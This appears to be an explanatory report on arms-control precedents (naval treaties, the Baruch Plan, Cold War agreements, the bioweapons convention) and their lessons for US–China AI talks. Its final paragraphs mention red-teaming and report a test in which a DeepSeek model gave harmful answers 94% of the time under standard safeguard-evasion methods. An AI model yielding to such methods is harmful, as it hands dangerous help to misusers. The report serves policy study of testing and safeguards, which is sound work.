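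A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to extend the limits to smaller warships. France and Italy stayed away. Britain offered to apply the 5:5:3 ratio to every type of ship, but at a total that no American government would pay to match. The Americans wanted Britain to accept a lower total that Congress would fund.

### The London treaty of 1930

The Depression and new governments in London and Washington made a deal easier. Under the 1930 treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the five powers gave up their right to start replacement capital ships between 1931 and 1936. The three largest navies also capped their cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not accept those limits. The United States could have 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12. An escalator clause allowed any of the three to exceed its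 limits if shipbuilding by a country not bound by those limits threatened its security.

Japan had again asked for 70%, this time in the smaller ships. Robert Craigie, the chief British negotiator, found a way to give it nearly that much without changing the formal ratio, by having the United States delay starting three of its 18 heavy cruisers until the end of the treaty period. Japan also received equal tonnage in submarines. British codebreakers were reading every delegation's telegrams, and for several weeks Britain understood the split between Japan's diplomats and its admirals better than either group did. Japan's civilian leaders accepted the compromise over the navy's objections.

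### Why Japan gave notice

Many Japanese officers had opposed the ratio from the start. Admiral Katō Kanji (not the navy minister Katō) reportedly wept when Japan accepted 60% in 1922 and shouted that war with America had begun. His side gained influence after 1930. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who had accepted the London treaty, died in 1931 after a nationalist shot him. Yardley published a book about his codebreaking the same year, and the news that Americans had read Japan's telegrams discredited the treaties and the politicians who had signed them.

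The Japanese army seized Manchuria in September 1931, although Japan had promised at the Washington conference to respect China's territory. A government intent on expansion had less reason to keep a treaty whose main attraction had been to save money. Japan demanded equality with the navies of the United States and Britain, and both countries refused. Japan gave formal notice of withdrawal on 29 December 1934 (EBSCO, *Japan Renounces Disarmament Treaties*), and the limits expired two years later. The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty in 1936 that kept limits on the size of ships but dropped the ratios.

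The American government had little to bargain with by 1935, because it could no longer credibly threaten the kind of naval building programme that Japan had feared in 1921. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968) notes that the fleet was below its treaty limits and that public opinion made rearmament difficult even after the talks had failed.

### Restraint or poor preparation for war

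Supporters of arms control have treated the naval treaties as a success. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Arms Control Wins* (1991) cited them as an example of mutual benefit when it urged the United States and the Soviet Union to agree on naval reductions. The three largest navies scrapped hundreds of thousands of tons of capital ships and, apart from agreed exceptions, started no new ones while the limits lasted. Japan's behaviour afterwards suggests that the limits had constrained it. In 1937 it began the *Yamato*, a battleship with 18-inch guns and nearly twice the old maximum tonnage. At least for the treaty's later years, this is hard to reconcile with Costlow's view that the treaty only ratified what governments had already decided.

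Critics argue that the treaties left Britain and the United States too weak to deter Japan. A Japanese government paper of September 1941 warned that American naval power would surpass Japan's after the following autumn, which gave Japan a reason to attack soon. Costlow partly blames the treaties for giving Japan that opportunity. He argues that Congress hesitated to fund ships that the next agreement might require it to scrap, and that Britain's Admiralty found it hard to ask for even the carriers the treaties allowed.

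But for most of the period the United States had fewer ships than the treaties permitted. Even in 1936 it did not plan to reach the permitted strength until 1942. Henry Stimson, who had led the American delegation in London, later wrote that Congress and the President, not the treaty, had prevented the building, and that the public had supported them. The criticism of the treaty is stronger for Pacific bases, where Article XIX forbade new work, though a Congress that would not pay for permitted ships might not have paid for bases either.

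Ferris makes a stronger case against the London treaty alone. He thinks the best outcome in 1930, even for Japan, would have been for the Japanese navy to wreck the conference. Britain and the United States would then have signed a treaty without Japan and begun replacing their battleships, and Japan would soon have fallen far below 60%. This depends on Congress funding the new ships during the Depression, which its record in the 1920s makes doubtful. The evidence supports the limited conclusion that the treaties held back battleship building for well over a decade and that the slow rearmament that followed was mainly a choice.

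### What a fixed ratio needs

A ratio requires both sides to count in the same unit. The Washington negotiators had to define a ship's "standard displacement", its weight when ready for sea but without fuel or reserve boiler water, before they could apply the 5:5:3 ratio. Greece and Turkey could not agree on a ratio in 1930 because their ships were too different to compare, so each promised to give six months' notice before ordering a new warship. Turkey and the Soviet Union made the same promise in 1931. Proposals to give the United States and China agreed shares of compute also have to find a unit that both countries can check.

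The weaker party must also be willing to accept its rank. Japan accepted its rank in 1922 because it expected to do worse in a naval race, but it stopped doing so when its leaders wanted an empire and the United States no longer looked ready to build warships. A country can also be more willing to accept a limit when it is years away from reaching it. In 1935 Adolf Hitler readily agreed to limit the German navy to 35% of Britain's, when Germany would have needed many years to build that many ships.

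## The Baruch Plan for atomic energy, 1946

When the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control in 1946, it was the only country with atomic bombs. No rival could match what it would give up, whereas in 1922 each of the three main naval powers had battleships to scrap. The American plan, named after the delegate Bernard Baruch, would have had an international body own or manage every dangerous nuclear plant in the world. The United States would have given up its bombs only at the end, once controls were in place. The Soviet Union replied with a plan that began with destroying the bombs, and the two governments never reconciled the plans.

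### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the officials in charge of American wartime science, estimated in September 1944 that the American atomic lead would last three or four years at most. They recommended international agreements to prevent secret research and surprise attacks. In December 1945, four months after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson led a committee to prepare the American position. The committee asked a board of consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity company, chaired the board, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was its leading scientist.

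The consultants thought inspection alone would fail because most of the steps towards atomic power are also steps towards a bomb. An inspector who found a uranium plant would have to guess what its owner intended. Their report of March 1946 proposed avoiding this problem by giving an Atomic Development Authority the sole right to mine and refine uranium and thorium and to run any plant that could make bomb material. Any such plant run by anyone else would be a violation, whatever the owner's intent. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US House of Representatives, quotes the consultants' view that the effort needed to build bombs would be too vast to hide.

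*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the Authority would have spread its plants across many countries, so that no country would gain a great advantage if the system collapsed. Governments and companies could still have run power reactors on "denatured" fuel, meaning uranium or plutonium mixed with another isotope to make it useless for bombs. Other scientists soon criticised this idea as impractical, and they turned out to be right. The distinction between safe and dangerous activities was therefore much less reliable than the consultants had hoped.

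The consultants' first draft barely explained how the United States would hand over its plants and knowledge. Acheson's committee insisted on a section about doing so in stages. Bush pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union had kept large armies, so giving up the bomb in one step would leave Moscow the stronger power. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built the bomb, wanted to know what position Americans would be in if someone double-crossed them. The consultants feared that a timetable would signal distrust, but they wrote one. It began with a survey of the world's uranium and thorium and left open when the United States would stop making bombs.

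### Baruch's changes

President Truman chose Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. His advisers came mainly from banking and mining. The members of Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups declined to stay on under him, partly so that they could criticise him if they disagreed.

Baruch's main addition was penalties for violators, fixed in advance. Acheson and Conant had seen their plan as a way to warn countries in time to act if another started building bombs. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto penalties, so Baruch proposed removing the veto in atomic matters. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he told the UN commission on 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). He argued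 that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. A year earlier, the American government had insisted on the same veto because it would not let other countries send its forces to war.

Baruch also weakened the Authority's control over mines. Mining companies had lobbied him against international ownership, so he gave the Authority "dominion" over raw materials, a vaguer term that left room for private operators. He kept the American concessions as the last step, so the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and give the Authority its remaining know-how only once controls and punishments were working.

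### The Soviet reply and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented his government's proposal five days later.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Survey of uranium and thorium worldwide | Treaty banning atomic weapons |
| Existing bombs | Disposal after controls take effect | Destruction within three months |
| Checking | International management of dangerous plants, inspection of the rest, free access for inspectors | A committee to study methods |
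| Violators | Agreed penalties, with no veto | Punishment under each country's own laws, with the veto intact |

In July Gromyko said Moscow could not accept the American proposals either as a whole or in part. The commission approved a report based largely on them at the end of December, with ten members in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history, the Soviet government objected that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so the commission's vote did not settle the matter. Baruch resigned, and the talks continued without result until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet bomb test.

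### Who gives up what first

Each plan would have left one side exposed if the process had stopped halfway. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have shown foreign surveyors its uranium while the United States still had its bombs and the factories to make more. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have walked away and lost little. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before any inspector started work. According to Wu, Soviet negotiators conceded that nothing guaranteed a second agreement on controls.

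Each government saw a danger in giving up its advantage first. In July 1946 Truman told Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. The same month Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, warned the president that the Soviets' only leverage was American ignorance of their atomic research and uranium, and that Washington wanted them to reveal both before it decided whether to proceed.

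Smaller, matched steps might have helped. For instance, the United States could have stopped making bombs on the day the uranium survey began. The Acheson–Lilienthal report allowed for this, but Baruch's timetable did not. Trading away the bombs in instalments would have been harder because there were so few. The United States had about seven in January 1946, and it kept the number so secret that Truman did not know it. An early count would have revealed to Moscow how small the American arsenal was.

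The quarrel over the veto mattered less than the time spent on it suggests. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all saw that if a great power broke the treaty, the United Nations would split regardless of its voting rules. Other countries would then be free to respond as they liked, even with war. But Baruch had told the American public that abolishing the veto was essential, and he could not easily drop the demand.

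### Opening a closed society

*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, attributes the plan's failure to states' resistance to giving up sovereignty. Gromyko did say that inspection was incompatible with sovereignty. Soviet leaders also feared that inspectors would find their atomic sites and that American bombers would then attack them. American generals including Curtis LeMay argued for using force before Moscow had a bomb. Stalin opposed foreign missions in any case, and the openness that inspection required might have weakened his hold on the country.

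Zaidi and Dafoe see the Baruch Plan as an example of the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. They find it hard to imagine monitoring that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

Documents from Stalin's files, which the historian David Holloway summarises in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that the Soviet position on inspection shifted somewhat. In October 1946 a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation warned that its position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. The next month Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. In later talks, though, Soviet delegates would accept only periodic visits to declared plants and offered almost nothing on hidden ones, which were the main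 worry. They also still wanted the ban on weapons to come first. In a November 1948 directive, included in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Moscow told its delegates that quotas on atomic production were useless without such a ban.

### Whether either side wanted a deal

Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. Holloway thinks Stalin used the talks to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up the American one. If Gromyko was right, changing the order of the plan's steps would not have saved it.

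Stalin had reason to doubt the Americans, who went on making bombs during the talks and never named a date for stopping. Historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that Baruch's team preferred no deal to a weaker one, expecting the United States to dominate atomic weapons for decades. By mid-1946 the administration had given up on agreement, and both it and Moscow were negotiating for propaganda. Lilienthal's consultants seem to have believed in their plan, but they no longer had any say in it.

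Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They doubt that better policymaking would have changed the result. In their view, a different result would have required something as large as equal military strength between the two sides, or a Soviet government content with second place. They acknowledge that the evidence on Soviet thinking is thinner than on American thinking, but the early start of Stalin's programme supports their view. The delegates argued mainly about the order of steps and the veto. If they had settled those points, the two governments would probably have disagreed about something else, because both meant to have the bomb.

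### Lessons for AI

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the episode for lessons that might apply to controlling AI and other powerful technologies. One hopeful lesson is that governments will consider proposals that normally look naive if a technology seems disruptive enough and ordinary politics seems to have failed, as it did after the Second World War. The plan became official policy partly because officials who thought mainly in terms of national power supported it, but they dropped it within months. Supporters of strict limits on AI would probably need the backing of similar officials, but would be unwise to rely on it.

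Secrecy also led the American government to misjudge how long its monopoly on the bomb would last. Groves controlled most of the information about the bomb and usually said that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build one. It needed four, about what Bush and Conant had expected. But Truman believed Groves, so he saw less reason to compromise. An error that large is less likely with AI models that outsiders can test, but it could still happen with models that a company keeps to itself.

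Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement of rules on dangerous technology may be more feasible than a single monopoly. The founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 gives this some support. The agency was far weaker than the Authority would have been, but governments agreed to create it.

### Where the comparison breaks

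Only the United States had the bomb in 1946, whereas both the United States and China now build frontier AI. Current treaty proposals still have to settle who gives up what first, but the two governments could order large training runs to stop on the same day. They could also restart them if the deal collapsed, while the United States could never have taken back the know-how it gave to the Authority. Because the United States leads in compute, a step that looks equal might set one side back much more than the other. Refusing a deal is also riskier for the leader now, because most estimates put China's lag in AI at months, whereas Baruch's team thought the American lead would last decades.

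Ownership would be much harder to arrange for AI. In 1946 governments controlled nearly all atomic work and hardly any business depended on it, so the Authority could have taken over the industry before it grew. Many private firms with customers all over the world now build frontier AI. The consultants' best idea, that a dangerous plant run by anyone other than the Authority is itself proof of cheating, also works badly for data centres, because the same building can serve ordinary customers or train a forbidden model.

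Two of the differences Zaidi and Dafoe listed in 2021 have since narrowed. They described AI research as far more open than atomic research, but leading American companies now guard their models closely. They also thought relations between the great powers were much less zero-sum than in 1946, but the United States began restricting chip sales to China in 2022.

Another difference that Zaidi and Dafoe identify between nuclear weapons and AI still holds, and it makes agreement on AI harder. Once a country can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack, more warheads add little to its security, so it can safely accept a limit. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop bringing a strategic advantage.

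## US–Soviet agreements of 1963 to 1972

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 persuaded the US and Soviet governments that they could stumble into a war neither wanted. By the late 1960s, each country could destroy the other even after a surprise nuclear attack, which made both more willing to accept limits on missiles. Between 1963 and 1972 they agreed on a hotline, a partial ban on nuclear tests, rules for warships that met at sea, and limits on missiles and missile defences. They also joined other countries in banning biological weapons. Most of these agreements lasted for decades, but the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on biological weapons almost from the start.

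### The hotline

On 26 October 1962, with Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and American warships around the island, Khrushchev sent President John F. Kennedy a letter suggesting a way out. The American embassy in Moscow translated it, encrypted it and cabled it home in sections, the last of which reached Washington nearly 12 hours after the embassy received the letter. Before Kennedy could reply, Radio Moscow broadcast a second letter, which added a demand that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers had to guess which letter to answer. The Soviet embassy in Washington also relied on slow communications, and its ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled giving coded cables to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. To save time, Khrushchev announced over the radio his decision to withdraw the missiles from Cuba.

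The United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum in June 1963 setting up a direct link, which opened on 30 August. The main teleprinter circuit ran by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a reserve circuit ran by radio through Tangier. Officials preferred text to speech because it gave each side time to translate and think. The link used commercial encryption machines from Norway, so neither country revealed its own codes.

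The memorandum required each government to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader, but not to send messages, answer them or be truthful in them.

*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) describes how the United States used the hotline to prevent miscalculation during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In June 1967 Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and American carriers in the Mediterranean launched aircraft towards the ship. President Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were going to investigate, so that Moscow would not think the United States was entering the war. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast. In December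 1979 President Jimmy Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, and Carter publicly called this false.

In a less famous agreement, signed in September 1971, each government promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war, and to do everything it could to make the weapon harmless. Each also had to report unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems if they could create a risk of nuclear war, and to announce in advance any missile test that would extend beyond its own territory in the other's direction. This agreement is a closer precedent for the AI incident channel of 2026 than the hotline is, because it defined the events that a government had to report.

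In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. War on the Rocks also cites a message of 31 October 2016 in which President Obama warned President Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

### Three inspections or seven

In 1963 the superpowers also tried to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests. Their instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a complete ban needed inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Khrushchev offered three visits a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that neither came from a seismologist. The Soviet government also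 had to consider what inspectors might learn about other military matters.

In August 1963, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. The treaty required no inspections and left out underground tests, which were harder to detect. After signing it, the United States and the Soviet Union tested only underground, and each carried out more tests than it had before. The ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the development of weapons.

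### Collisions at sea

The Soviet navy expanded quickly in the 1960s and began to follow American fleets around the world. Ships from both sides cut across each other's paths, aimed guns at each other and shone searchlights into each other's bridges at night. Aircraft flew low over ships. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. A year later a Soviet bomber flew low past the carrier *Essex* and then crashed, killing its crew. In November 1970 the British carrier *Ark Royal* struck a Soviet destroyer that was shadowing it in the Mediterranean, and two Soviet sailors died.

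In 1968 the United States proposed talks on incidents at sea, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. Naval officers did much of the negotiating. Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

Its rules covered ordinary seamanship:

- Ships had to follow the international collision rules and stay well clear of each other. A ship watching a fleet had to keep far enough away not to endanger it.
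- Crews could not simulate attacks by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. They also could not shine searchlights at a ship's bridge or launch objects towards it.
- Pilots had to take great care near the other side's ships and aircraft, and could not perform aerobatics over ships or simulate attacks on them.
- Each navy had to signal its intentions when manoeuvring close to the other, and normally give three to five days' warning of exercises that might endanger shipping or aircraft.

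Soviet negotiators wanted to fix a minimum distance between ships. The Americans refused because it would have hampered their surveillance and led to arguments about where ships had been. The agreement states only that ships should keep clear, so captains must judge the distance themselves. It does not cover submerged submarines or limit the number or location of either country's warships.

The two navies met every year to review how the agreement was working. Officers brought photographs, films and ship's logs, and went through the past year's complaints in private. Between meetings they raised incidents through the naval attachés at their embassies, so a dangerous manoeuvre did not have to become a diplomatic quarrel. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when Carter cut many other contacts with Moscow.

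Published American figures suggest that serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year by the early 1980s. The figures depend on what captains chose to report, and some of the fall may reflect better relations in the 1970s. But in 1983 the Soviet fleet was larger and sailed further afield than in 1968, and relations with the United States were very poor, so one would expect more incidents without the agreement. Sean Lynn-Jones, a political scientist who studied the agreement in 1985, called it "a quiet success" and thought the lack of publicity had helped.

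The rules did not stop deliberate confrontation. During the 1973 war, when the two countries had about 150 ships in the Mediterranean, Soviet vessels rehearsed attacks using American carriers as targets. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships off Crimea. The American ships had entered Soviet-claimed waters to assert a right of passage. The agreement was better at preventing accidents and reckless behaviour by captains than at stopping actions that a government had ordered.

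### Limits on missiles and missile defences

The day after the naval agreement, President Richard Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles. An interim agreement, usually called SALT I, limited the launchers for missiles that could reach the other country.

Both governments came to see missile defences as dangerous. If one side could shoot down most of a weakened counter-attack, it would have more reason to strike first, and the other side would build more missiles to overwhelm the defence. The Soviet Union had begun building interceptors around Moscow but feared that the United States would pull ahead in the technology. It also wanted the United States to recognise it as an equal. The United States wanted to stop the growth of the Soviet missile force.

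The ABM Treaty allowed each country 100 interceptors at each of two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. In 1974 the two governments agreed to keep only one site each. The treaty had no end date, but either party could withdraw with six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

The treaty also controlled radars, which take years to build and so are a good early sign of a nationwide defence. Each side had to place new early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outwards, where they would be less useful for guiding interceptors.

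SALT I was meant to last five years while the two governments negotiated a fuller treaty. It froze the number of land-based launchers, including those under construction, and capped the number of submarines.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Launchers on submarines (maximum) | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines (maximum) | 44 | 62 |

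Each country had to retire older launchers to reach its submarine maximums. The Soviet Union received higher limits partly because the agreement did not count bombers or the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had about three times as many bombers and was also ahead in warheads per missile. Senator Henry Jackson still objected to the unequal limits, and Congress adopted his resolution urging the president not to accept lower levels for the United States than for the Soviet Union in any future treaty.

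### Warheads that the limits missed

The United States began testing missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target, in 1968, and the Soviet Union did so in 1973. A ban on these missiles would have made the limits on launchers much more meaningful, but in 1970 each side proposed one that the other could not accept. The American proposal banned testing and deployment and required inspectors on Soviet soil. It would have let the United States keep what it had learned from its tests while stopping the Soviet Union from catching up. The Soviet proposal allowed testing but banned production and deployment. American officials replied that satellites could not see inside a factory or under a missile's nose cone.

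SALT I limited the number of launchers but did not ban multiple warheads on a missile, so both countries fitted more warheads to the missiles they were allowed. By the early 1980s each had thousands more than in 1972. Competition moved to what the agreement had left out, as it had with cruisers after the Washington treaty. Measured by warheads, SALT I did little to limit the destructive power of either side.

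### Counting from space

Each country verified the SALT agreements without inspectors, using its own "national technical means", chiefly photographic satellites, along with radars and stations that monitored missile tests. American satellites had been returning film of the Soviet Union since August 1960. A missile silo took many months to build, needed roads and heavy equipment, and could not be moved. The negotiators limited launchers rather than missiles largely because satellites could count silos but could not detect missiles stored in a warehouse.

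Both agreements barred each side from interfering with the other's means of verification or deliberately hiding things from them. This was a substantial concession from Moscow, which in 1960 had shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory and put the pilot on trial. The ban also gave spy satellites some legal protection, although the United States did not publicly admit to having photographic satellites until 1978.

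Because of Soviet secrecy, the American negotiators supplied the figures for both sides' weapons, and the Soviet delegation offered none. General Nikolai Ogarkov, the delegation's senior officer, once took an American delegate aside and asked him not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of Ogarkov's civilian colleagues, who were not supposed to know about them.

A Standing Consultative Commission, with members from both governments, met in private at least twice a year to handle complaints. The Americans asked about new silos seen in 1973, and the Soviet side said they were for launch control, which later evidence supported. The Soviet side complained about large shelters that hid American silos during building work, and the Americans eventually made them smaller. In 1976 the Soviet government admitted that it was late in dismantling old launchers. None of these disputes became a crisis, but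 the commission could not impose a decision and relied on both sides wanting to settle them.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It was about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. The ABM Treaty banned early-warning radars with that location and orientation. The Soviet government claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The Reagan administration called the radar a violation of the treaty.

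Later accounts by Soviet officials suggest that Moscow chose the Krasnoyarsk site to save money. One radar there could cover an area that would otherwise have needed two in the far north, where building on frozen ground was expensive. American members of Congress visited the unfinished site in 1987. In October 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar was an open violation, and Moscow agreed to dismantle it.

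Satellites found the breach years before the radar could have worked, but getting the radar removed took six more years and required a Soviet leadership that wanted better relations with the West. A single radar posed little danger in the meantime. Verification from space gave the United States time to respond, which matters most when a violation takes a long time to become useful. A government that detected a forbidden AI model after training had finished would have much less time.

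The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended lawfully in June 2002, when the United States withdrew. President George W. Bush had given notice in December 2001 because he wanted defences against missiles from smaller countries.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons, opened for signature in April 1972, six weeks before the SALT agreements were signed, and took effect in 1975. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were its depositaries, the governments that formally look after the treaty.

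Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in November 1969. His advisers considered them unreliable because their effects depended on the weather and took days to appear. The United States could also answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. The advisers worried, too, that American research might show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention therefore required the United States to give up little that it still wanted.

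Vaccine research uses many of the same microbes and much of the same equipment as weapons research. The convention therefore bans microbes and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, including protection against disease. It also bans weapons designed to deliver them. Whether a culture of anthrax is legal depends on how much there is and why the laboratory has it.

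The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Satellites were of limited help because a plant for making anthrax can look like a pharmaceutical factory.

Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership expanded its biological weapons programme under the cover of Biopreparat, a network of ostensibly civilian institutes. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme. They developed strains of plague and anthrax that resisted antibiotics and prepared to produce smallpox in large quantities. In April 1979 a military plant at Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed more than 60 people downwind. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed this. Western governments learned the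 extent of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Soviet biologists had told their leaders that genetic engineering could make biological weapons much more effective. Many Soviet officials also assumed that the United States was cheating. Raymond Garthoff, who served on the American SALT delegation, has argued that American intelligence encouraged this belief by using double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret programme. The United States did not let inspectors into its laboratories, so it could not easily have disproved the reports.

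From 1995, negotiators tried to add inspections to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The administration of George W. Bush rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American drug companies and of research on defences against biological attack. The trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe between verifying compliance and protecting security applied here too.

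### Visibility and usefulness

| Agreement | Could the other side see a breach? | How useful was the forbidden thing? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Yes, from a distance | Useful, but underground tests could largely replace it | Testing moved underground |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Yes, at the scene | Limited | Fewer incidents, some deliberate breaches |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Yes, by satellite | Doubtful, as defences were costly and easy to overwhelm | Lasted 30 years, with one admitted major breach |
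| SALT I, 1972 | Yes, for launchers | Very useful, but both already had many | Largely kept, while warheads multiplied |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Rarely | Little for the United States, great for the Soviet leadership | Secret Soviet programme |

Whether the two countries kept these agreements seems to have depended on both how visible a breach would be and how useful the weapons were. Launchers were extremely useful, but both countries kept to the SALT I limits, and any large breach of those limits would have been visible. The United States could have hidden biological weapons but gave them up because it saw little use for them. The worst breach was by the Soviet Union, which wanted biological weapons and could make them in secret.

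Five agreements are too few to separate these causes from others. The superpowers may have chosen to limit things they did not much want, as critics say of the Washington treaty. The ABM Treaty gives this view some support. In 1969, before the treaty, the Senate came within one vote of blocking American missile defences. In 1976, the United States closed its only site within months of finishing it, although the treaty allowed the site to keep operating. But the treaty did constrain the United States in the 1980s, when President Ronald Reagan wanted defences in space. His administration tried to reinterpret the text to allow more testing, which would have been pointless if the treaty had not restricted it.

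### Which precedents writers on AI use

Much recent writing on US–China AI talks draws on the examples of the hotline and the naval agreement. War on the Rocks groups the AI channel and dialogue of September 2026 with these earlier confidence-building measures, and warns that a government can easily abandon them. For example, Russia announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness. Even so, a departure from agreed behaviour can be an early warning.

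American and Chinese scholars have proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University took part in the dialogue that produced the proposals. Jiang warns that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too fast for people to intervene. The 1963 hotline cut the time needed to send a message, but leaders still needed hours to translate, discuss and answer it. There may be no time to negotiate during an AI incident, so a hotline for such incidents might need rules agreed in advance, such as a duty to shut down the system responsible.

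Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, use a more recent model, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement that the United States and China signed in 1998. It set up regular talks on safety at sea but, unlike the Incidents at Sea Agreement, did not itself set rules for ships and aircraft. Godek and Elmgren think such talks can last if they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides.

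The 1998 agreement has a less encouraging record than the US–Soviet one. China cancelled the talks in August 2022 to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they did not resume until April 2024. On 24 October 2023, while the talks were suspended, a Chinese fighter made a series of dangerous high-speed manoeuvres around an American B-52 bomber over the South China Sea. *The U.S.-China Crisis Waiting to Happen* (Foreign Affairs, 2025) opens with this incident. The US–Soviet reviews continued through worse crises, which suggests that Beijing sees more value in suspending talks as a protest than Moscow did.

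In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent a weapon from being armed without a code. It shared information about these locks with Moscow, because a stolen or misused Soviet weapon would also have endangered Americans. Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, an essay in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*, cite American scientists' sharing of technology against unauthorised nuclear use as a precedent for AI. They want the two countries to discuss how to test models for dangerous abilities and how to build safeguards, while keeping the details secret. They do not propose slowing AI development.

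Under this approach, experts could compare ways of organising a "red team", a group that tries to break a model's safeguards, without revealing which tricks work. They could discuss filters and limits on use, but not techniques that require access to a model's inner workings. Knight and Singer argue that the need is urgent because some Chinese models are easy to misuse. In American government tests, one DeepSeek model gave harmful answers 94% of the time when testers used standard methods of getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for similar American systems. Knight and Singer add that China must improve its own testing for exchanges to be worthwhile, and suggest including experts close to government, such as those at Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab.

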